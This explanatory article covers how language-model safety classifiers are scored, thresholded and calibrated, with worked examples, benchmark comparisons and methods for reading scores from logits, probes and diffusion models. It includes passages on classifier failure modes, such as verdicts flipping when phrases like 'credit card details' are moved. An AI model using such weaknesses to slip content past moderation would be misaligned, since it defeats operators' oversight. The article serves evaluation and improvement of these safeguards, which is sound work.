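# Calibration and Threshold Setting of Language-Model Safety Classifiers

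## Guard models, scores and thresholds

A guard model is a language model that developers train or prompt to judge whether a text breaks a content policy. Companies that run chatbots use guard models to check what a user typed, or what the chatbot is about to reply, and label it "safe" or "unsafe", for example. Most guard models can also give an unsafe score, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that the text is harmful. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system blocks or flags every text that scores at or above it. The scores may be poorly calibrated, meaning that they do not match how often texts with those scores are actually harmful. The threshold may also block too many harmless texts or let too many harmful ones through.

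Guard models grew out of tools for moderating online comments, such as Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service. The term "safety classifier" covers both. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional classifier infers the content policy from thousands of examples that people have labeled safe or unsafe, without seeing the policy itself, so a new policy requires new training. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) instead puts the policy in the input. Meta's model receives a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, the conversation, and an instruction about whose messages to judge. It first outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the violated categories on a second line. The score comes from the probability that the model gives to that first word.

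### Screening the prompt, the response or both

Inan and colleagues treat classifying prompts and classifying responses as separate tasks, because users mostly ask for things and chatbots mostly provide them. In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is harmless, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo, which falls under criminal planning. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines prompt classification as estimating p(Y|X), the probability of a label Y given the user's text X. Response classification estimates p(Y|X,R), where R is the chatbot's reply, so a guard that screens responses also reads the prompt as context.

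Screening the prompt stops harmful requests before the chatbot generates a reply. Screening the response lets the chatbot handle a bad request well, for instance by declining it, and the user loses an answer only if the answer itself is harmful. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* recommends using both for extra security. It also reports that in some internal tests, prompt screening reduced policy violations more than response screening did, but also increased refusals more. Meta gives no figures and warns that results may vary, but the direction is plausible because a prompt filter has to act on what a reply might contain.

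Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety Reconstructed* that researchers also use guards outside live traffic, to score attacks on chatbots and to measure how often a model refuses. A badly placed threshold in this work distorts the published result rather than blocking anyone.

### The model families

Meta's Llama Guard series returns a verdict and category codes. The current version, Llama Guard 4, has 12 billion parameters, accepts text and images, and covers 14 harm categories. NVIDIA's *Llama Guard 4 12B* (2025) gives its release date as 29 April 2025, and Lek and colleagues name no later version in their 2026 paper. Google's ShieldGemma takes one harm policy at a time and outputs "Yes" if the text violates it and "No" if it doesn't. Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* lists first-generation text models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and a second-generation image model with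 4 billion.

Seungju Han and colleagues released WildGuard in 2024. It outputs "yes" or "no" on whether a request is harmful and also covers responses. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested this release in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*. NVIDIA's Aegis family, also from 2024, consists of two models, Defensive and Permissive. NVIDIA's later guards use the Nemotron name, and the model directory LLM Reference lists a 2026 model among them in *Nemotron 3 Content Safety vs ShieldGemma 2*.

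IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* shows that Granite Guardian has reached version 4.1. The readme in Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1* describes an 8-billion-parameter model that gives either a quick yes/no score or a written chain of reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard (2025) has a "controversial" label between "safe" and "unsafe". OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard as a research preview in October 2025, in 20- and 120-billion-parameter sizes. It takes any policy a developer writes and returns a conclusion with its reasoning.

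### Ten prompts and two thresholds

In an invented example, a guard scores ten prompts, four harmful and six harmless, and the operator compares the error rates at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.3.

| Prompt | Truth | Unsafe score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for building a pipe bomb | harmful | 0.97 | blocked | blocked |
| An email that poses as a bank to collect passwords | harmful | 0.91 | blocked | blocked |
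| How to kill a frozen process on a Linux server | harmless | 0.78 | false block | false block |
| A story in which a chemist explains how to make a nerve agent | harmful | 0.66 | blocked | blocked |
| Which household cleaners are dangerous to mix | harmless | 0.45 | allowed | false block |
| A polite-sounding note to frighten a former partner | harmful | 0.38 | miss | blocked |
| The use of gas in the First World War | harmless | 0.21 | allowed | allowed |
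| Side effects of ibuprofen | harmless | 0.08 | allowed | allowed |
| A birthday poem for a colleague | harmless | 0.03 | allowed | allowed |
| A recipe for lentil soup | harmless | 0.01 | allowed | allowed |

The false-block rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless prompts that the system blocks. It is 1 in 6 (17%) at the higher threshold and 2 in 6 (33%) at the lower. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful prompts that the system lets through. It is 1 in 4 (25%) at the higher threshold and zero at the lower. A threshold's operating point is this pair of rates.

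Papers on guard models more often report recall and precision. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the system catches, or one minus the miss rate. It is 75% at a threshold of 0.5 and 100% at 0.3. Precision is the share of blocked prompts that are harmful, which is 3 of 4 (75%) at 0.5 and 4 of 6 (67%) at 0.3. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.75 at the higher threshold and 0.80 at the lower one.

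Lowering the threshold caught the threatening note but also wrongly flagged the question about cleaners. No threshold classifies all ten prompts correctly, because the harmless Linux question scores higher than two of the harmful requests. Moving the threshold trades missed harmful prompts for false alarms, or the reverse, and only a better ranking of the prompts can reduce both.

A guard's operating point also depends on the texts it screens. Meta reports that Llama Guard 4 has a recall of 69% and a false-block rate of 11% on English chatbot responses from an in-house test set. Across seven other languages, its recall averages 43% and its false-block rate 3%. Harsh and colleagues ran it on 79,331 English texts from four public collections and found a recall of 33%. The precision they report, 79%, implies the same 11% false-block rate as in Meta's English test. Part of the gap in recall surely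 comes from their benchmark. Most of its texts, and all of its harmless ones, come from a collection of web text whose labels depend on automatic toxicity scores. The benchmark also counts profanity as harm, although profanity is not one of Llama Guard's categories. Neither test predicts what an operator with different traffic would see.

### Curves that cover every threshold

Researchers compare classifiers without fixing a threshold by using the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false-block rate as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly picked harmful text scores higher than a randomly picked harmless one. The ten prompts form 24 such pairs (4 × 6), and the guard scores the harmful prompt higher in 21 of them, for an area of 0.875. Random guessing gives an area of 0.5.

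The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall in the same sweep. A common way to compute the area under it (AUPRC) is to go down the ranked list and average the precision at each harmful prompt. In the example these precisions are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/6, and the average is 0.85. Inan and colleagues chose this measure because it focuses on the unsafe class and helps select a threshold. Their model scored 0.945 on prompts from its own test set and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real user prompts.

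The AUPRC depends on how rare harmful prompts are, but the ROC area does not. Suppose we replace each harmless prompt in the table with 100 similar prompts that have the same score, so that the guard scores 600 harmless prompts and 4 harmful ones. The ROC area stays at 0.875, but the AUPRC drops to 0.51. Precision at the lower threshold falls from 67% to 2%, because the guard now blocks 200 harmless prompts along with the 4 harmful ones. Most real traffic is harmless, so precision on a benchmark where half the texts are harmful is a poor guide to precision in use.

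Both areas depend only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score in the table would change neither area, but it would lower the score of the story about the nerve agent from 0.66 to 0.44, below the 0.5 threshold, and double the miss rate to 50%. A guard can therefore rank texts well and still make poor decisions at its default threshold.

*ShieldGemma* (Google's ShieldGemma Team, 2024) lists an AUPRC of 0.588 and an F1 of 0.254 for OpenAI's moderation service on ToxicChat, and its comparison table labels the F1 as the best that any threshold achieves. If both figures came from the same scores, the F1 could not be the best achievable, because a classifier whose F1 never exceeds 0.254 has an AUPRC of at most about 0.32. The team took its outside figures from earlier papers, and the F1 most likely comes from a fixed threshold that suited this dataset badly.

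### What the score adds to the verdict

A guard that returns only a verdict, with no score, gives the operator a single, fixed operating point. The ShieldGemma Team criticises some earlier guards for this, citing WildGuard as a model that outputs binary labels instead of probabilities. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) makes the same criticism of image classifiers, because different applications tolerate different risks. The lack of a score also makes evaluation harder. Inan and colleagues could not compute an AUPRC for GPT-4 used as a moderator, because their set-up gave them no probabilities, or for Microsoft's Azure service, which returns a severity from 0 to 6. For Azure, they tried each cut-off from 1 to 6 and kept the best one. Harsh and colleagues report a ROC area for every guard, but their values match the simple average of recall and one minus the false-block rate, which is what the calculation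 yields when the only input is a yes/no verdict and so describes a single threshold.

Qwen3Guard's three labels fall between a verdict and a score, since an operator can count "controversial" as either safe or unsafe. Harsh and colleagues found that counting it as safe gave 47% recall and 89% precision, while counting it as unsafe gave 84% recall and 69% precision. They consider the second setting justified because they think a missed harm is worse than a false alarm. However, the precision figures understate the increase in false alarms. The same numbers imply that the share of harmless texts blocked rises from about 7% to 46%. Many of those texts were deliberately borderline, so the rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, but few operators could accept a rate anywhere near 46%. A full score would let them look for a threshold between the two settings.

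There is also a theoretical case for putting a threshold on a single score. Lek and colleagues built a guard whose score is the logarithm of the ratio between the text's probability if it were unsafe and its probability if it were safe. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on this ratio has the lowest miss rate of any rule with the same false-block rate. This guarantee requires the true probabilities, which a guard model can only estimate.

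Reviewers can also use the scores to decide which cases to check first. A reviewer with time for three of the ten prompts could take those closest to the 0.5 threshold, which are the cleaners (0.45), the threatening note (0.38) and the nerve-agent story (0.66). That review would catch the one miss, but not the Linux question, which the guard wrongly flagged with a score of 0.78. Overconfidence does practical harm here because errors with extreme scores never reach the reviewer.

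Finally, scores let an operator combine classifiers more finely than by voting. Where a tool returns one score per harm category, Inan and colleagues and the ShieldGemma Team both use the highest as the overall score. This is often good enough for ranking, but the result is not necessarily a probability of harm. A text that scores 0.4 for harassment and 0.4 for hate speech gets 0.4 overall, although two independent risks of that size would give a 64% chance of at least one violation. OpenAI combines classifiers in sequence. In domains such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content and a slower reasoning model reviews it. The small classifiers need high recall, and therefore a low threshold, because the reasoning model reviews only the content they pick out.

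## What a harmfulness score is supposed to estimate

A probability is the probability of some event. If a guard's scores are calibrated, about 70 of every 100 prompts that it scores at 0.7 should be harmful, but "harmful" can mean that the text breaks a written policy, that a reader would call it harmful, or that somebody will get hurt because of it. People also use the word for how bad the harm would be, which is a matter of degree and not an event.

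### Four readings of 0.7

In the invented example of ten prompts, the guard gave a score of 0.66, or roughly 0.7, to a request for a story in which a chemist explains how to make a nerve agent. If the operator's policy bans instructions for chemical weapons, even in fiction, the request definitely breaks it. The score is the guard's estimated probability that a prompt breaks the policy, and it is accurate if seven in ten prompts with that score do. If the operator switches to a policy that allows fiction, fewer of those prompts break it, and the same scores become too high.

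A policy may also not specify whether it covers the request or the resulting material. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) labels the two separately, as "intent" and "content". When a user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker and the chatbot refuses, the conversation has harassing intent but no harassing content, so a single harassment score cannot be the probability of both.

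If the score refers to readers instead, 0.7 means that a randomly chosen person has a 70% chance of calling the request harmful. Some readers may take the request as help with a thriller plot, and others as a request for usable instructions. If 70% of a large population would call the text harmful, a panel of three reaches a harmful majority 78% of the time, a panel of five 84% of the time, and a panel of a hundred almost always. A score that matches the share of readers who object is therefore too low for majority-vote labels when that share is above half, and too high when it is below half.

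As an estimate of the chance that somebody gets hurt, 0.7 would be too high by several orders of magnitude. Most people who ask for such a story only want to read it, and the rest would still need materials and skill to cause harm. Operators can rarely check such an estimate, because they seldom learn what users did with an answer.

Ranking the same texts by severity can reverse their order. A request for a rude limerick about a named neighbor almost certainly breaks a harassment policy, so a well-calibrated guard might score it at 0.95, although it would do little damage. The nerve-agent story is less likely to break the rules but involves a weapon that can kill many people. An operator who wants to limit the expected damage needs to know both the probability of a violation and its severity.

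### How much raters disagree

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more safety ratings per item than the three to five typical of most annotation projects. In one part of the dataset, 123 raters in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations between people and a chatbot. The team removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 ratings per conversation. Raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering harm, bias, misinformation and other policy matters, and a single "yes" counted as an "unsafe" rating. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

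Trust-and-safety experts also labeled every conversation. They disagreed with the raters' majority vote on 34% of conversations, choosing "unsafe" when the majority chose "safe" on 30% and the reverse on 4%. The experts' unsafe rate was therefore 26 percentage points higher than the majority's. A classifier whose average score matches the experts' rate on these conversations must overstate the majority's rate by the same amount, however well it ranks the conversations.

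The gap is probably narrower on ordinary traffic, because people wrote these conversations to provoke the chatbot. The experts also define the rating guidelines, so they may have applied them more closely. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere differences of opinion from rater error needs more work.

Other studies find similar disagreement on other material. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed to some degree on 85% of the online comments they rated. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated the harmfulness of each chatbot response on a five-point scale. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.82 on responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.69 on responses from Mistral's Pixtral 12B. On the Pixtral responses, the raters disagreed notably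 even at the most harmful end of the scale.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, identify three causes of disagreement among annotators. Annotators may misunderstand the task, for instance by judging the user's question instead of the reply. The policy may be ambiguous, such as when it bans "offensive language" without saying whether that includes quotations in teaching material. Or the annotators may hold different values. Better training can fix misunderstandings and better wording can reduce ambiguity, but when annotators' values differ, a majority vote only hides the minority's view. Oesterling and colleagues note that language models that label data, like human annotators, frequently disagree about whether an output is safe.

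### Benchmarks that label the same text differently

Benchmarks turn these judgments into fixed labels, and those labels depend heavily on how each harm category is defined. Berlin and Swanda of Cisco had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 label the same 392 conversations from HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, under six definitions of each category. Four definitions came from published taxonomies, including those of OpenAI and Llama Guard 3, and two were their own. For hate speech, labels from any two sources differed on 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000. For non-violent crime, labels from two definitions differed on 209 to 587 per 1,000. Short definitions of non-violent crime do not specify whether it includes, for example, copyright infringement or drug manufacturing, so the model has to guess.

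A shared category name can mislead because its meaning may depend on the domain. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *POLY-GUARD*, a benchmark built from more than 150 policy documents in eight domains, that a "privacy violation" means something different on social media than in human resources. They compared guards only by their verdicts, partly because they saw no clear evidence that guard models' internal probabilities are calibrated likelihoods of unsafe content.

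Public benchmarks also differ in how strict their labels are. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3Guard on several of them, counting its "controversial" label first as unsafe and then as safe. Counting it as safe raised the F1 score from 63.8 to 81.3 on ToxicChat and from 68.5 to 81.0 on OpenAI's moderation dataset, but lowered it from 86.2 to 82.4 on NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0. Part of this pattern may come from prevalence, because false alarms reduce precision more where harmful prompts are rare. Still, neither way of counting "controversial" works best on all the benchmarks, and a guard that matches one benchmark's labels will look too strict or too lenient on another.

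### FlexBench and FlexGuard

Ding and colleagues built FlexBench, a benchmark that defines safety at three levels of strictness. It contains 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses, each with a severity tier of benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. The strict regime treats only benign content as safe. The moderate regime also allows the low tier, and the loose regime allows both the low and moderate tiers. A language model proposed the labels, human annotators corrected them in two rounds, and a senior annotator settled the remaining differences.

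The team then tested existing moderators under each regime. For guards that output "safe" or "unsafe", they computed an unsafe score and chose a threshold for each regime on a 400-item validation set. For general models such as GPT-5, they wrote the regime's rules into the prompt. The table gives F1 scores for prompts, with two calculated rows for comparison.

| Moderator | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
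|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| FlexGuard | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |
| Calculated: always 85% recall and a 20% false-block rate | 82.9 | 77.9 | 69.4 |
| Calculated: blocks everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

Ding and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3Guard's F1 falls by 19.2% in relative terms, or 16 points, from the strict regime to the loose one. Most of this drop need not reflect any weakness in the guard, because F1 falls as the harmful share of the data shrinks. Half of FlexBench is benign and the other four tiers are equally large, so the harmful share goes from 50% under the strict regime to 37.5% and then 25%. A moderator with constant error rates would lose 13.5 points, as the first calculated row shows.

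The results on responses are better evidence of brittleness. Qwen3Guard scores 69.2 on them under the strict regime, 81.2 under the moderate and 79.5 under the loose. The strict score is the lowest even though that regime's larger share of harmful responses should have raised it, so what Qwen3Guard classifies as unsafe does not fit the strict definition.

Some of the other low scores probably come from how the team chose thresholds. On responses, WildGuard's F1 is 66.67 under the strict regime and 54.55 under the moderate one, exactly what it would get by blocking everything. With its ordinary verdicts, it reaches 77.5 under the moderate regime.

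FlexGuard, the remedy that Ding and colleagues propose, is a guard model with 8 billion parameters that gives a harm category and a risk score from 0 to 100. To create its training data, a stronger language model scored examples against a written rubric with 20 points for each severity tier. The team then rescaled the scores to fit each example's original label, 0–40 for safe and 40–100 for unsafe, so a raw score of 70 becomes 28 for a safe example and 82 for an unsafe one. FlexGuard first learned to imitate the rubric-based reasoning and scores, then was trained with reinforcement learning that gave more reward the closer its score came to the target. An operator can use thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for the three regimes or pick a threshold on a small labeled sample. FlexGuard's results in the table use the second method.

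Ding and colleagues use "calibrated" to mean that this score follows severity. In one of their examples, a response that describes torture methods gets 94 points. It starts with 80 for detailed violent methods and gains 8 for their concentration, 3 for their number and 3 because violence takes up at least half of the text. These points are not frequencies, so a score of 94 does not mean that 94% of similar responses break a policy.

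Under the loose regime, where all moderators were tested on the same items, FlexGuard leads Qwen3Guard by 11 points. An otherwise similar model trained only on safe/unsafe labels averaged 64.3 on prompts, against 81.8 for the full version, which suggests that the severity information helps. However, FlexGuard was trained on the same severity rubric that defines the benchmark's tiers, and its competitors were not. A single model may also have drafted both the benchmark's labels and FlexGuard's training scores, since Ding and colleagues report identical rates of agreement with humans for both, 69.9% on prompts and 63.2% on responses. On public benchmarks with ordinary labels, FlexGuard's lead mostly disappears. It averages 84.0 on prompts, against 84.4 for the best competitor, and 88.3 on responses, against 87.6.

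### What commercial services say their scores mean

Commercial services differ on whether their scores refer to categories, readers or severity. *Moderation*, OpenAI's current documentation, defines each score from 0 to 1 as the model's confidence that the input contains content in a given category. The violence category covers content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury". In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86, which is reasonable for a depiction of violence but is weak evidence of whether the image is harmful. OpenAI advises developers to use the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions. It also warns that rules built on the scores may need recalibration when it upgrades the model.

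OpenAI used to define the event differently. *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, a developer forum post, quotes earlier documentation in which the score was the model's confidence that the input violates OpenAI's policy and "should not be interpreted as probabilities". The current page no longer includes this warning, but it doesn't claim that the scores match observed frequencies.

Perspective API's *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online* describes the score from Google's Perspective API as the likelihood that a reader will perceive a text as toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. About seven in ten readers should therefore perceive a comment with a score of 0.7 as toxic. A high toxicity score does not mean that the comment is extreme, because Perspective API has a separate score for "severe toxicity".

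The severity level in Microsoft's Azure service rates how severe the consequences of showing the flagged content would be. The scale for text runs from 0 to 7, though it stopped at 6 in the version that Inan and colleagues tested. Microsoft's content filters use four levels: safe, low, medium and high. Violent scenes in fiction are "low" if they do not glorify violence, while instructions for violence that could cause mass harm are "medium". The nerve-agent story could be either, depending on how much chemistry it contains. Because the levels are grades and not probabilities, an operator can check whether Azure assigns the right grade but not whether "medium" is calibrated.

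A single company can also define its scores in two ways. The moderation provider Sightengine says in *What do the confidence scores returned by the API mean?* that its image scores reflect the model's confidence that an image contains a given thing, while its text scores reflect how likely someone is to find the text problematic. Using a threshold of 0.7 for both would therefore apply two different rules.

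### Whether a true rate of harmfulness exists

To say that a guard is overconfident, we have to compare its scores with the true rate of harmful content. One could object that if experts, ordinary readers and rival benchmarks all give different rates, there is no true rate, and a calibration error is only a disagreement with whoever wrote the labels. Aroyo and colleagues make the related argument that diverse raters challenge the traditional notion of a "gold" label.

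The usual reply is that calibration needs only a fixed target. Once an operator has written a policy and decided who interprets it, every text either breaks the policy or doesn't, so we can measure what fraction of texts with a score of 0.7 break it. The result is well defined but applies only to that policy, just as a weather forecaster can be calibrated for rain at one station, whether or not the forecasts are calibrated elsewhere.

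Berlin and Swanda give some evidence that a policy can be precise enough for this. They wrote a rulebook for each category, over 300 lines for harassment, with decision rules and rulings on borderline cases, and had six language models label real ChatGPT conversations. With a one-paragraph definition, the models disagreed on 2 to 66 conversations per 1,000. With the rulebook, the rate fell below 3 per 1,000 for the strongest models, and the largest reduction was 57-fold.

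Precise rules are only useful if the labeler can follow them, and human readers gained less from the rulebook than language models did. On non-violent crime in HarmBench, three people who had read it were not unanimous on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three language models. GPT-5.4 Nano, the weakest model in the ChatGPT test, had a disagreement rate about ten times that of the larger models in its family.

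Agreement also differs from correctness, because models can share a misreading. Berlin and Swanda refined their rulebooks by finding cases where models disagreed and adding rulings, so the method favors wording that models interpret alike. But they tested on conversations they had not used for this refinement, which makes the improvement more credible.

Oesterling and colleagues argue that clarifying an ambiguous policy often means choosing whose view of harm counts, so the dispute moves from the individual labels to the wording of the policy. Someone still has to decide, for example, whether a chemist in a story may explain a synthesis. An operator who adopts another company's guard model also adopts that company's decisions about what counts as harmful. The operator needs to label a sample under its own policy before it can take a score of 0.7 to mean that seven in ten items with that score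 violate that policy.

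## How a score is read out of a guard model

A guard model generates its verdict as a word, such as "unsafe". The unsafe score usually comes from numbers the model computes just before it generates that word.

### From logits to a score

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a number, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

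To get an unsafe score, a program runs the guard up to the point where the verdict should come, takes the logits of the two verdict tokens and ignores all the others. Liu and colleagues give the general rule. For a guard that answers "safe" or "unsafe", with z standing for a logit, it is:

unsafe score = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

In the invented example of ten prompts, the polite-sounding note to frighten a former partner scored 0.38. The guard might have assigned a logit of 14.71 to "unsafe" and 15.20 to "safe". Raising e to these powers gives about 2.45 million and 3.99 million, and 2.45 / (2.45 + 3.99) = 0.38.

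The score depends only on the gap between the two logits, because adding the same amount to both leaves it unchanged. It equals the sigmoid of the gap, 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)). A gap of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a gap of 2.2 gives 0.90, 4.6 gives 0.99 and 6.9 gives 0.999. Gaps of 10 and 14 both give scores that round to 1.000 at three decimals, so an operator who wants to rank the most suspicious texts should store the gap instead of the rounded score.

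### Probability that falls outside the pair

Guards differ in their verdict tokens. Liu and colleagues list "safe" and "unsafe", "harmful" and "unharmful", and "yes" and "no" as possible pairs. ShieldGemma computes a separate score for each policy by dividing the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

Dividing by the combined probability of "safe" and "unsafe" discards whatever probability the model gave to other tokens. Suppose a guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.44 and "safe" 0.06, and the other half goes to words such as "Sorry" and "I", which would begin a reply to the user instead of a classification. The score is 0.44 / 0.50 = 0.88. A text with 0.88 on "unsafe" and 0.12 on "safe" gets the same score, although the model gave all its probability to the two labels. An operator can tell these cases apart by recording the combined probability and treating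 texts with a low total as unclassified.

Some of the missing probability may belong to the same verdict in a different spelling, because "Yes" and "yes" are separate tokens. If a guard gives 0.30 to "Yes", 0.25 to "yes", 0.35 to "No" and 0.05 to "no", the score for "yes" is 0.46 when only the capitalized tokens are counted and 0.58 when both spellings are. At a threshold of 0.5, the text passes under only one of these methods. IBM's Granite Guardian avoids this problem by summing over several tokens for each verdict.

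Another way is to write the prompt so that little besides a label fits next. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), an Apple study of language models as classifiers, ended each prompt with the opening of a data field named "classification". The probabilities of the two labels then typically added up to nearly 1.

### Dependence on the prompt template

Every score also depends on the template, meaning the instructions and formatting that surround the text. Liu and colleagues note that each probability is conditional on the instruction, though they omit it from their notation. A developer who rewords the question or drops a harm category gets a different score for the same text, and a threshold chosen for the old template may no longer fit. If a guard normally prints a line break before its verdict, a program that reads the first output position compares the probabilities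 of "safe" and "unsafe" where the model would normally print the line break.

A shared template for prompts and responses can cause a subtler error. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then an unsafe one, and asked guards to judge the response. The correct verdict is "safe" both times, but with the unsafe prompt the share of "unsafe" verdicts rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard, and 6 for LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues built.

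ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's NemoGuard use separate templates for the two tasks, and their shares hardly changed. ShieldGemma's result is weak evidence because two of its three sizes flag little at the default threshold. NemoGuard flags far more, and its share still changed by only 0.4 points, so separate templates seem to help.

### When the logits are hidden

Anyone who runs an open model can read its logits, but a commercial service may return only a verdict, or the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens. If a service lists the top five tokens, with "unsafe" at 0.97, the fifth token at 0.002 and "safe" missing, then the probability of "safe" is at most 0.002 and the score is at least 0.998. Many texts may share that lower bound, and the operator cannot then rank them. Other services return their own scores, but Liu and colleagues left these out of their tests because the numbers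 could not be read directly as probabilities. Azure returns one of eight severity levels, which allows only seven places to put a threshold.

When a model's logits are hidden, an operator can prompt it to output a confidence score instead. Chegini and colleagues prompted models to give a number from 0 to 100 along with the classification. This works with any chatbot, but the scores take few distinct values. If a model outputs 100 for 3% of harmless texts, an operator who wants to block at most 1% of them has no usable threshold, because a threshold of 100 blocks 3% and any higher threshold blocks nothing. Chegini and colleagues suspect this coarseness is why these scores did worse than token probabilities at strict thresholds.

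Another way is to run the guard several times with random sampling and use the share of "unsafe" verdicts as the score. For a guard that answers directly, this only approximates the score the logits would give. If the true score is 0.38, ten runs will typically produce between two and five "unsafe" verdicts, so the estimate is rough, and it takes ten runs instead of one. The method also fails if the service always returns the most likely answer, because all ten verdicts are then the same.

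Repeated sampling seems better suited to reasoning guards, which write out their reasoning before the verdict, because that reasoning may differ each time. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) resampled the reasoning of GuardReasoner-VL, a 3-billion-parameter guard that accepts text and images, five times per case and compared the verdicts in pairs. The paired verdicts disagreed only 2.5% of the time on text and 7.8% of the time on images.

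An average disagreement of 2.5% leaves little to build a score from. When five verdicts split four to one, 4 of the 10 possible pairs disagree, and when they split three to two, 6 disagree. If Na compared all the pairs, only about 4 to 6 texts in 100 had any split. The rest would get a score of exactly 0 or 1, including texts that the guard misjudged five times in a row.

### Classification heads and probes

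Developers who control the model can get a score without using the verdict word. They can add a classification head, a small extra layer that turns the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, into a score. Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, processes the request, the response and any image in one pass and takes the activations at the last token. The head compares them with six learned reference vectors, two for safe content and four for harmful content. It measures how much more closely the activations match the harmful vectors than the safe ones, and a sigmoid turns this difference into the unsafe score. Na's settings keep the difference between −10 and 10, which is wide enough for scores very close to 0 or 1.

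Na trained ResponseGuard on the same 123,093 examples as GuardReasoner-VL but used only the labels, without the written reasoning. ResponseGuard had a slightly higher average F1 on responses (77.3 against 76.6) and a lower one on prompts (75.9 against 78.7). The lead on responses is too small to mean much, especially since ResponseGuard trailed on three of the five text datasets and the two guards have different base models. ResponseGuard took 68 milliseconds per verdict, while GuardReasoner-VL took about 10 seconds. This speed lets ResponseGuard rescore an answer after every sentence while the chatbot is still writing it.

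A probe is an even smaller classifier that reads the activations of the chatbot itself, so the operator doesn't need to run a separate guard model. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, describe the standard version. For each prompt, the activations from one layer of the chatbot are averaged over all tokens to give a vector z. With a learned weight vector w and a learned constant b, the score is:

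unsafe score = sigmoid(b + w · z)

A linear probe like this gives each activation a fixed weight, regardless of the others. Oldfield and colleagues add terms for products of two or more activations, so that a combination can count as evidence of harm even when none of them does alone. They train these terms one order at a time and freeze the earlier ones. The linear score, which takes little compute, therefore stays available, and each further term adjusts it. On some chatbots and some categories of harmful prompts, the extra terms raised accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe.

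Oldfield and colleagues trained their probes on WildGuardMix, a public dataset of about 87,000 labeled training examples, many of them written to deceive a classifier. A probe fits only one layer of one chatbot, so the operator must train a new one after every model update.

### Scoring the text instead of the verdict

All of these methods ask which label fits a text. LLaDA-Guard turns the question around and asks which label better explains the text. Its score, the logarithm of the ratio in the Neyman–Pearson argument, can be written as a difference:

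s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

A positive s means the text is more likely as an example of unsafe content than of safe content. When LLaDA-Guard scores a response, it also conditions both probabilities on the user's prompt, but the prompt itself is not scored.

LLaDA-Guard is a masked diffusion model, which fills in hidden words using the visible words on both sides, whereas most language models predict each word from the words before it. To estimate how well the label "unsafe" explains a text, the program hides about 15% of the tokens, shows the model the label and the remaining tokens, and records the probability the model gives each hidden token. It adds up the logarithms of these probabilities and scales the sum to the length of the whole text. It then repeats this with the label "safe".

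In an invented example, a prompt has 20 tokens, three of them hidden. The three log probabilities add up to −4.2 under "unsafe" and −4.5 under "safe". Multiplying by 20/3 gives −28 and −30, so s is 2. The scaling also magnifies noise. If the first sum had been −4.35, s would have been 1. Lek and colleagues therefore average the results over three random choices of hidden tokens for each label, and found that repeated passes improved calibration on their validation data.

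The sigmoid function converts s to an unsafe score between 0 and 1, so an s of 2 becomes 0.88. Bayes' rule justifies reading this score as a probability only if safe and unsafe texts are equally common. Where 1% of traffic is harmful, the same evidence gives odds of exp(2) × 1/99, or a probability of about 0.07. Correcting for the 1% rate would not change the ranking of texts, but an operator who took 0.88 to mean that 88% of such texts are harmful would be badly wrong.

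Lek and colleagues argue that training a guard on a single verdict token encourages it to rely on suspicious fragments, while their method has to account for the whole text. To illustrate this, they revealed prompts to several guards from left to right and recorded the unsafe score along the way. In one prompt, the scores of ordinary guards rose sharply at the words "credit card details", and moving those words could reverse the verdict. LLaDA-Guard's scores rose more gradually.

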